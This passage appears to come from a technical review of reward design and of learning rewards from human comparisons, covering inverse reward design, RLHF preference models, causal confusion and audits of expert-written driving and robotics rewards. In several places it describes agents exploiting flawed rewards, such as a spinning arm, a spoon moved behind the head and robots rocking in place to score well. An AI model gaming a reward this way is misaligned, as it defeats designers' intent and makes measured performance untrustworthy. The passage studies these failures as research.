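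These totals are large for human judges. A program supplied all the answers, using the true reward and a standard model of how people choose between trajectories. Doubling the noise in that model, which would reduce accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%, worsened results in the gridworld. Further training on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the treatment worse, so a repair may hold only for about as much optimisation as the agent received during the repair.

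One of the two guarantees covers a version with additional exploration, in tasks where return is a weighted sum of known features. That version's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. The other guarantee is weaker and covers the version in the main experiments. Once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the comparisons contain no errors and cover every pair of trajectories from the two policies. This guarantees very little when the reference policy is random.

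### Whether designers' errors are predictable enough

Inverse reward design needs a correct model of how designers go wrong, and that model can't be inferred from a written reward function alone. In the formula exp(β × J), changing the sign of both β and the true reward leaves every probability the same. A designer who hates lava and tends to write rewards that serve that preference is therefore indistinguishable from one who loves lava and tends to write rewards that defeat it. The method rules out the second designer by assuming that β is positive.

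Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the corresponding result for behaviour, that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function given a suitable theory of the person's errors. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the theory of errors gives an explanation that is about as simple. Most people would accept that designers don't systematically write rewards opposed to what they want. It is harder to say whether an approximately correct account of their errors is good enough.

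*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce an enormous error in the reward inferred from their demonstrations. However, the example it constructs places the person's deviations from the model at exactly the actions in the data. If raising a reward weight never makes an action less likely and then more likely again, the average squared error in the inferred weights is at most proportional to the error in the model. Small model errors also did little harm in tests with simulated biases and with people playing a Moon-landing game.

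Large or lopsided errors can seriously distort the inference. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating people's systematic mistakes, such as looking only a few steps ahead, as random harmed the inference far more than the mistakes themselves did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that wrong assumptions about which options a person had can, in the extreme case, move a robot towards the opposite of the true reward. For a designer, the options are the reward functions they could have written. If Alice's test map had contained lava that her sensors could not tell from dirt, no reward function she could write would have made the robot avoid it. A robot that assumed she could have written one would conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

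The assumption that designers tune rewards to particular environments has better support, since audits described in a later section found expert rewards that hold only in some settings. A designer can also account for errors in a reward without modelling them in detail. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimizes the policy for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, though someone still has to supply that correlation. The lower the correlation, the less the proxy's return counts and the larger the penalty for departing from a reference policy.

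### When the right term is missing

Inference can recover a term the designer forgot if the candidate rewards include it, as they did when the robot had a lava indicator. If no candidate includes the term, its prior probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, when none of the robot's candidate rewards includes distance from the table. A robot that only infers which candidate is right will settle on a wrong one. Their robot also estimates β to measure how well its candidates explain the person's behavior. If the push looks like a mistake under every candidate, the estimate falls, which indicates that the candidates are missing something. The test is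 less reliable with a richer set of candidates, because one of them can usually explain any single push tolerably well. The robot then treats the mismatch as noise until the person has given many more corrections.

Once the robot has detected that its reward is missing a term, a person can teach it that term directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot's arm from positions where the missing quantity is high to positions where it is low. The robot learns the quantity from these movements and adds it to the reward. This took less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations, and the resulting reward generalized better to new situations.

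Reward repair needs no list of terms, because its network can respond to anything the state records. The pandemic proxy had no term for political cost. In another test, the researchers deleted the traffic reward's main term, vehicle speed, and repaired the result after one round of comparisons. But the repaired function is still a Markov reward, so it can't express preferences like those on the narrow road unless the state records the earlier choice. The comparisons must also include whatever the designer forgot. If neither the agent nor the reference policy ever encounters lava, no comparison can reveal that the stakeholder minds it, whereas a cautious planner can avoid lava the first time it appears.

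## Learning a reward function from people's comparisons, 2017 to 2026

Reward repair starts from a written reward function, but for some tasks nobody can write a plausible one. Few people could say which joint angles and speeds make a good backflip, though most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. A designer can instead ask people to compare pieces of behaviour and learn the whole reward function from their answers, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is best known for fine-tuning language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt.

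### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to tasks that need neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to collect more of the currently estimated reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marks one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A learning algorithm keeps refitting the reward network to all the answers so far.

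The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If G₁ and G₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is

P = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

Suppose the network currently gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The predicted probability is then e²/(e² + e), or 0.73. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual answer. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. To reduce the loss, the algorithm raises the total of the chosen clip and lowers the other, in proportion to the error in the prediction. A surprising answer therefore pushes the totals 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, times as hard as an expected one. (A later section describes a different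 loss, built on rank agreement.)

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. How consistently people choose indicates the size of that difference. If they pick the first clip 73% of the time, the totals differ by 1, and if they pick it 95% of the time, by 2.9. An error-free ranking of trajectories contains no distances (see the first section). The Bradley-Terry model recovers distances from people's inconsistency by assuming that they choose less consistently when two clips are closer in value. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

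In 2017 experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

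### What a person judges in a clip

The formula assumes that people compare the total reward collected within each clip, called the partial return. This total leaves out anything that happens after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip ends just before the crash, so it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one for the scrape. The first clip therefore has the higher partial return, though most viewers would probably prefer the second.

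Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the best policy. The regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose the bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. It is the partial return plus the value V that the person expects from the clip's last state onwards, though this expectation may be wrong.

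In the gridworld from the earlier sections, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, each of the three scores ranks the following two clips differently. In clip A, an agent three cells from the goal takes one step away from it. In clip B, an agent ten cells away takes one step towards it. The labeller knows the map and expects the agent to go straight to the goal afterwards.

| Score | Formula | Clip A | Clip B | Better clip |
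|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Regret (lower is better) | Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] | 2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 − 9 = −10 | A |

Regret and bootstrapped return disagree here because the clips start in different states. In a deterministic environment, and with correct expectations, regret equals V\*(s₀) minus the bootstrapped return, so the two scores always rank clips with the same starting state the same way. When outcomes are random, they can disagree even on those clips. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return and a high bootstrapped return, but its regret is positive because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

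In the terms of the first section, a clip represents a lottery over complete trajectories, which differ in what might happen after the clip's last state. Two people who rank complete trajectories the same way can therefore disagree about which of two clips is better if they expect different continuations. An algorithm that ignores the continuations treats this disagreement as a difference in goals.

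There is some evidence that people do look ahead. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their learned rewards were positive for behaviour that usually came before high reward, which made learning faster. Marklund and Van Roy interpreted this as a sign that people's answers reflected the rewards they anticipated. But when people look ahead while comparing chess clips, they will often choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen, and a partial-return learner will then reward capturing queens as an end in itself. The same confusion of means with ends left agents at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

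### When the answers determine the reward

Knox and colleagues asked what unlimited comparisons would reveal if people judged by a given score. They call a model of choice identifiable if every reward function that fits such data perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one.

Regret passes this test. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the clips that rank highest are the optimal ones. A reward function that fits all the answers must rank the same clips highest. These clips show which actions are optimal in each state, and therefore which policies are optimal. The guarantee covers only the optimal policies, and matching them is the weakest of the four standards in the first section. It also requires labellers who can recognise optimal behaviour.

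Partial return fails in three settings:

- **Answers without noise.** As in the driving example, the order of the outcomes doesn't settle whether a risk is worth taking. An even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 is better than a certain 0, and an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10 is worse, but a person who compares single outcomes gives the same answers in both cases.
- **Episodes of varying length.** Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the ranking of such episodes, as an earlier section showed. But it changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the answers can't reveal the constant. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their tasks, and many later researchers have done likewise.
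- **Clips of a single step.** The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, so they cannot reveal it. The best-known language-model applications treat a whole response as one step.

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to see which score real people follow. Reaching the destination added 50, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted 1 or 2 per move. Subjects first learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or chose to hit sheep, which left 50 subjects and 1,812 answers.

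Always guessing 50% gives an average loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for people's actual answers, so regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them closely. The difference mattered more for the learned rewards. Both models produced near-optimal driving when trained on all the answers, but regret did so more often with between about 18 and 90 answers. Partial return's results also depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

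Regret also has a weakness, because the learner must assume that people know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot on a grid with a treasure to its right. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer to see it go left. A learner that knows the true map and uses regret to interpret this choice will conclude that the person values something on the left. With bootstrapped return, the learner can instead attribute the choice to a high expectation V at the left edge and keep the reward at the treasure.

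Their theorem assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over lotteries, and that the person judges each clip by imagining how things would continue from there. Under these assumptions, if r and V together reproduce all the person's choices between clips, then r ranks all lotteries over never-ending trajectories as the person does. This guarantee is much stronger than agreement on the best policies, and it holds even if the person is wrong about how things would continue.

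Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when people choose by one score but the learner assumes they use another. The table shows whether a learner that knows how the environment works would learn an aligned reward from unlimited data.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
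| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" at the top left is consistent with Knox and colleagues' findings because the settings differ. Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, and they let people compare clips of any length. A very long clip visits good and bad states in some proportion, so comparing such clips, like comparing lotteries, can show how much better one outcome is than another.

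Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption in theory, but the learner has to estimate V as well as the reward, which takes more data. In a simulated world of 25 cells, the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reduce the typical error in the reward to a tenth of its range. Comparing clips that end in the same state helps, because V then cancels out. The people in these tests were simulated, so it remains unclear how well bootstrapped return describes real labellers.

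### What labellers believe about the agent

What happens after a clip ends depends on the agent as well as the environment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long road is better if it sometimes drifts. A labeller who overestimates the car's ability may therefore teach it to take the short road, where it can drift off the cliff.

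They replace the best policy in the regret formula with the policy that the labeller expects the agent to have after training. In their account, the ideal belief about that policy is whichever one leads to comparisons that train the best policy. Under simplifying assumptions, if the labeller's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100δ, so a small misjudgement could in principle cause a large loss.

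Simulations only partly supported the idea. An agent crossed a grid between cliffs and took a random action a fixed share of the time. When that share was 30% or 50%, the best policies came from labels made by assuming exactly that much randomness. At 10%, labels made by assuming a perfect agent led to a higher average return than labels made by assuming the true rate (3.1 against 1.5).

The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real answers. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Each group had 46 people. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the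 people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour during training. This should help with the current agent. But labels that allow for a clumsy driver favour the long road, and a reward function learned from them may still favour it after the driver improves. The stakeholder's ordering of complete trajectories would not change as the driver improved.

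### Changing how people answer

A designer can try to get people to compare trajectories the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits how they already compare them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first released in 2025, revised in April 2026).

The most direct method was to display each clip's partial return or regret next to it. People's answers became clearly more consistent with whichever number they saw, and the learned rewards improved. This isn't possible in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

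Training people to work out either regret or partial return themselves also changed their answers, with ten subjects in each group. Those who learned regret gave answers that led to better reward functions. Those who learned partial return followed it closely, but their answers led to worse reward functions than untrained people's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems, which mean that even answers that follow it faithfully can leave the reward function undetermined.

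When the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then asked them about an unfamiliar spaceship game, only the partial-return training carried over. Subjects in the regret group found it harder to concentrate, so fatigue may explain the difference. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, since untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the partial-return group's answers fitted partial return after training.

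The easiest change was to the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some subjects saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, only the wording about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect on the answers, and the effect was small. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved answers significantly closer to those that regret predicts.

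These groups are too small to show which wording is best, but they show that the wording can matter. For now, the choice of score makes little difference to most language-model training, where each comparison covers a single response and the scores are mostly the same. It will matter more if developers ask people to compare long conversations or the work of agents that take many steps.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

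Developers usually check a learned reward function by testing how often it predicts comparisons that were left out of its training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a good score on this test can be weak evidence that the reward is right, even when the labellers answer consistently and the learner interprets them correctly. The researchers trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, with labels derived from a known true reward, and then trained agents on the learned rewards.

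| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so the learning algorithm was not at fault. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun scored 45.0, while one trained to reach the target scored 3.4.

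The feeding task shows how this happens. Nearly all the clips showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. In such clips, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rise and fall together, so a reward function can predict people's comparisons equally well with either. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling. A reward function that uses the signed difference therefore gives the agent more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

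New test pairs don't reveal the error because they cover only familiar kinds of behaviour, as the correlation checks on written proxies do. Tien and colleagues found that reward functions with over 99% accuracy sometimes produced poor policies, and that higher accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy.

One remedy is to collect comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Later comparisons let people see such behaviour and mark it down. Christiano and colleagues also picked pairs for which several reward networks gave different predictions, an early attempt at choosing informative comparisons, though random pairs worked better on some tasks.

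Accuracy also does not measure how much rewards differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of language-model training, that two reward functions with almost any given accuracies can improve a policy at very different speeds, so the more accurate one can be worse to train on. The slower one gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs that the policy currently produces. If three answers score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, their order may be perfect, but changing the policy would increase the reward very little.

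### Asking people for their reasons

A single comparison doesn't show why a person preferred one trajectory to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that must pick up a box big enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every pair, a reward for redness fits the person's choices as well as a reward for size. The robot may then reach for a small red box when a large blue one is available.

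To fix this, they ask the person for a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". The method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a language model turns the reason into a list of the same length, which defines a direction. The method splits each trajectory's numbers into a part along this direction and a remainder, then trains the reward so that the part along the direction accounts for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards, so colour can no longer explain why one was better.

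The researchers tested this by swapping the colours after training. In the picking task, a reward function trained on comparisons alone was right 54% of the time. One trained on comparisons from two tasks, with opposite colours, reached 60%, and adding reasons raised this to 82%. When the agent saw camera images instead of exact positions, the figures were 17%, 17% and 71%. With exact positions, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still produced 78%. In one pulling task, however, the strict method did slightly worse than training without reasons.

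A program supplied all the comparisons and reasons, and its reasons were always true, whereas people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that decided their choice. Even correct reasons have limits. In the feeding task, "the spoon gets closer to the mouth" names the correct quantity, but if no clip shows the spoon behind the head, the learner still has to guess how that quantity behaves there.

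### Whether there is an ordering to learn

Everything so far in this section assumes that people have a preference ordering and that the difficulty is recovering it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people's preferences may be incomplete and that people may form them only when they have to choose.

Someone with a preference gap between two options finds neither better, yet does not regard them as tied. For example, a person may face a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the options were tied, a slightly higher income in the second country should make the person prefer to emigrate, but for many people it would not. Such preferences violate completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions,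 so no single utility function represents them exactly.

The standard method of learning from comparisons hides such gaps. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people marked as impossible to compare, and Knox and colleagues left out "can't tell" answers. The learned reward function still gives every trajectory a number, so it ranks those pairs too.

A reward function can respect every preference a person has and still rank options the person can't compare. Suppose someone ranks A+ above A but can't compare either with B. Returns of 2 for A+ and 1 for A respect that preference whether B gets 1.5, 50 or −50. Whether the agent chooses B then depends on how the network happened to generalise from other pairs. That hardly matters for two routes to the same shop, but in a choice like the one about emigrating, the person would want to know that the agent had reached a question they hadn't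 settled.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that keep such questions visible, for example a reward with several components or a range of utilities instead of a single number. They also concede that a utility function can be a useful approximation, and that reward functions are usefully compact, whereas a list of comparisons between all possible trajectories would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Most of the experiments in this section, from backflips to deliveries, involve such tasks.

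The claim that people construct their preferences is harder to answer. If people work out what they prefer from their reasons and values at the moment of choice, the circumstances of the question partly determine the answer. The effects of wording and of crash videos fit this account, though they don't prove it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their methods as changing only how people express a fixed reward function, which is reasonable in their experiments because they had taught the subjects that function beforehand. Real stakeholders have no such list of values to consult, so a designer who rewords the question may change their preferences as well as how they express them, and can't tell from the answers alone whether this has happened.

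Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The ordering would then come from these standards, and it may leave many pairs of trajectories unranked. A designer who then uses reinforcement learning still needs an ordering, because someone has to judge which conduct meets the standard and turn those judgements into rewards.

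## What audits of expert-written reward functions found, 2021 to 2026

Researchers collected or built most of the faulty reward functions in the earlier sections for their flaws, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often. An audit instead takes reward functions that specialists wrote for their own projects and checks whether they rank behaviour as people would.

### Nineteen driving papers and eight checks

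In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars in simulation or on the road. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus a few from respected driving venues. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

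They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four only suggests that it might.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, added without a safe method | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks against human consensus | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
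| Risk tolerance | A higher accepted risk of failure than people would accept | All 9 accepted far too much |
| Loopholes | A bad habit in the trained agent that the reward encourages | One example, in a racing game |
| Missing terms | An outcome people care about that the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward that only serve to make an agent learn better | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
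| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. These are usually signs of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe in the sense of the earlier section on orderings. In the racing game, the designers noticed that their cars took poor lines through corners because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

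Knox and colleagues defend a term for fuel, even though it could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, because people really do want to save fuel. With the right weights, using more fuel to avoid a collision raises the total reward, so an agent that maximises the total will do it. By contrast, nobody wants a car to be in the middle of its lane for its own sake, so an agent that gives up something else to stay there has made a bad trade.

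### Crashing or staying parked

Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway through a drive, but a reward function can easily reverse this preference. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for the crash that follows, so its return is 3, while a parked car's return is 0.

Knox and colleagues estimated the returns of both trajectories, and of a safe arrival, for nine of the ten papers they examined closely. In the tenth, a collision was impossible.

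| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |
| Driving in town, rewarded for distance | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Driving on a motorway | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving in town, rewarded for the right speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
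| Driving in town with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 174.8 | 549.6 |
| Driving in town on turn-by-turn commands | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Racing in a video game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

(For the pedestrian task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71. The published reward formula, at the speed the auditors assume, gives −2,342, which also matches the indifference point they report.)

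Only the first two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. The roundabout reward is an example of what went wrong in the others. It gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at a good speed, minus 0.1 for the time taken, and subtracts 10 points for a collision. At the maximum rate, the car makes up for that penalty in about a fifth of a second. In the town task with rewards for distance, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while a car that is wrecked loses 0.00002 points for the damage and 2 for leaving the lane.

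These returns are estimates, because the auditors had to assume several route lengths and speeds. They often took the route to be one kilometre long, but the exact length hardly matters for most of the seven failures. On the roundabout, a car that crashed after one second would still have a return of 38, against −50 for staying parked. The racing game is a weaker example of failure, because nobody expects a player to avoid crashes as a real driver would. Without that game, six of eight reward functions fail.

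The auditors also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it. Discounting would make distant crashes matter even less. Knox calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, an event 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its full value.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

A reward function that ranks crashing, parking and arriving correctly can still accept too much risk, as the driving example in the first section showed. The indifference point measures this. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds, and 1 − p the probability that it ends in the crash. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

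G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Its indifference point, the success probability at which crossing and staying parked have the same expected return, is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.83. The reward function therefore ranks a car that crashes on one crossing in seven above a car that stays parked. The indifference point for the pedestrian task is 0.96. The other seven reward functions have no indifference point, because they rank even a certain crash above staying parked.

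To compare these figures with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted them to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for each crash, and the crash itself adds half a route:

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The intersection route is about 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 km per collision. The pedestrian route is 40 metres long and gives 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, the auditors estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most per kilometre, by multiplying that group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimate.

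The human figure is a rough estimate that counts only collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator records every collision. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the strictest reward function would still be 200 times too lenient.

### Whether a realistic penalty would stop learning

In the comparison, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, which equals 100,000 crossings of the 20-metre intersection. Each safe crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 points, rather than the published 10, to require the same level of safety. The size of this gap suggests why designers keep crash penalties low.

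An untrained car crashes often. With a penalty of 180,000, its best available policy is to stay parked, and a learning algorithm may settle on that before the car improves. On this argument, the agent can gather experience only if the penalty is lenient.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the learning method should solve it, for example by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. They add that no fixed penalty suits all of training, because a penalty low enough for a beginner is too low for a competent driver. They suggest writing the true reward function with the risk tolerance that people want, then training with a smaller penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

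The audit did not test this schedule and lists such a test as future work. Another practical problem is that some learning algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would make the collision penalty the same size as the reward for arriving.

Keeping the true reward separate would be useful even if the schedule failed. When an agent trained on a lenient penalty crashes, its designer needs to know whether it learned badly or learned the behavior that the reward function favors. Only three of the eight closely examined papers with shaping reported their agents' returns. The other five reported other measures, such as success rates, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

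### Later audits

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same habits in driving rewards three years later. It reports that most of the papers it covers simply add up their reward terms, that nine leave out comfort, and that none adapts the reward to the driving context. The simplest collision penalties are the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. At least five of the papers are also among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, so the two samples are not independent. Abouelazm and colleagues also consider the eight checks hard to apply by hand. A person has to think of a bad behaviour before checking whether the reward function encourages it, and there are too many possible traffic situations to go through them all.

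*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports an audit of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. The benchmark's reward function for walking combines terms for an upright posture, a forward speed of about one metre per second and little effort. Two of the paper's authors rated clips of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling. Nine policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well. Rocking in place would be unacceptable even to stakeholders who might tolerate an ugly gait as long as the robot walked forward.

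The environments used to train language models also need checking. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 merged fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during one run. Some of the published environments contained leaked answers or broken tasks.

### How experts write rewards

Because audits of finished reward functions can't show how the mistakes got there, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of these, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A designer who works this way trains an agent, watches what it does, adjusts the reward and repeats until the agent behaves well. The resulting reward function may suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used.

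They studied this risk in a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the ways between them. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

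A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In the order used by Booth and colleagues, they apply when the agent is:

1. hungry and thirsty
2. hungry but not thirsty
3. thirsty but not hungry
4. neither

The true score corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Designers might change these numbers to help the agent learn, for instance by rewarding it for drinking.

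### Rankings that change with the algorithm

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the true score their agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 for unrelated orders.

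Changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In one of the most extreme cases, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 6 with 0.99, over 1,000 training runs.

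Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents on 107 expert-written reward functions with four algorithms. In five of the six comparisons between algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13, and in the sixth it was 0.25.

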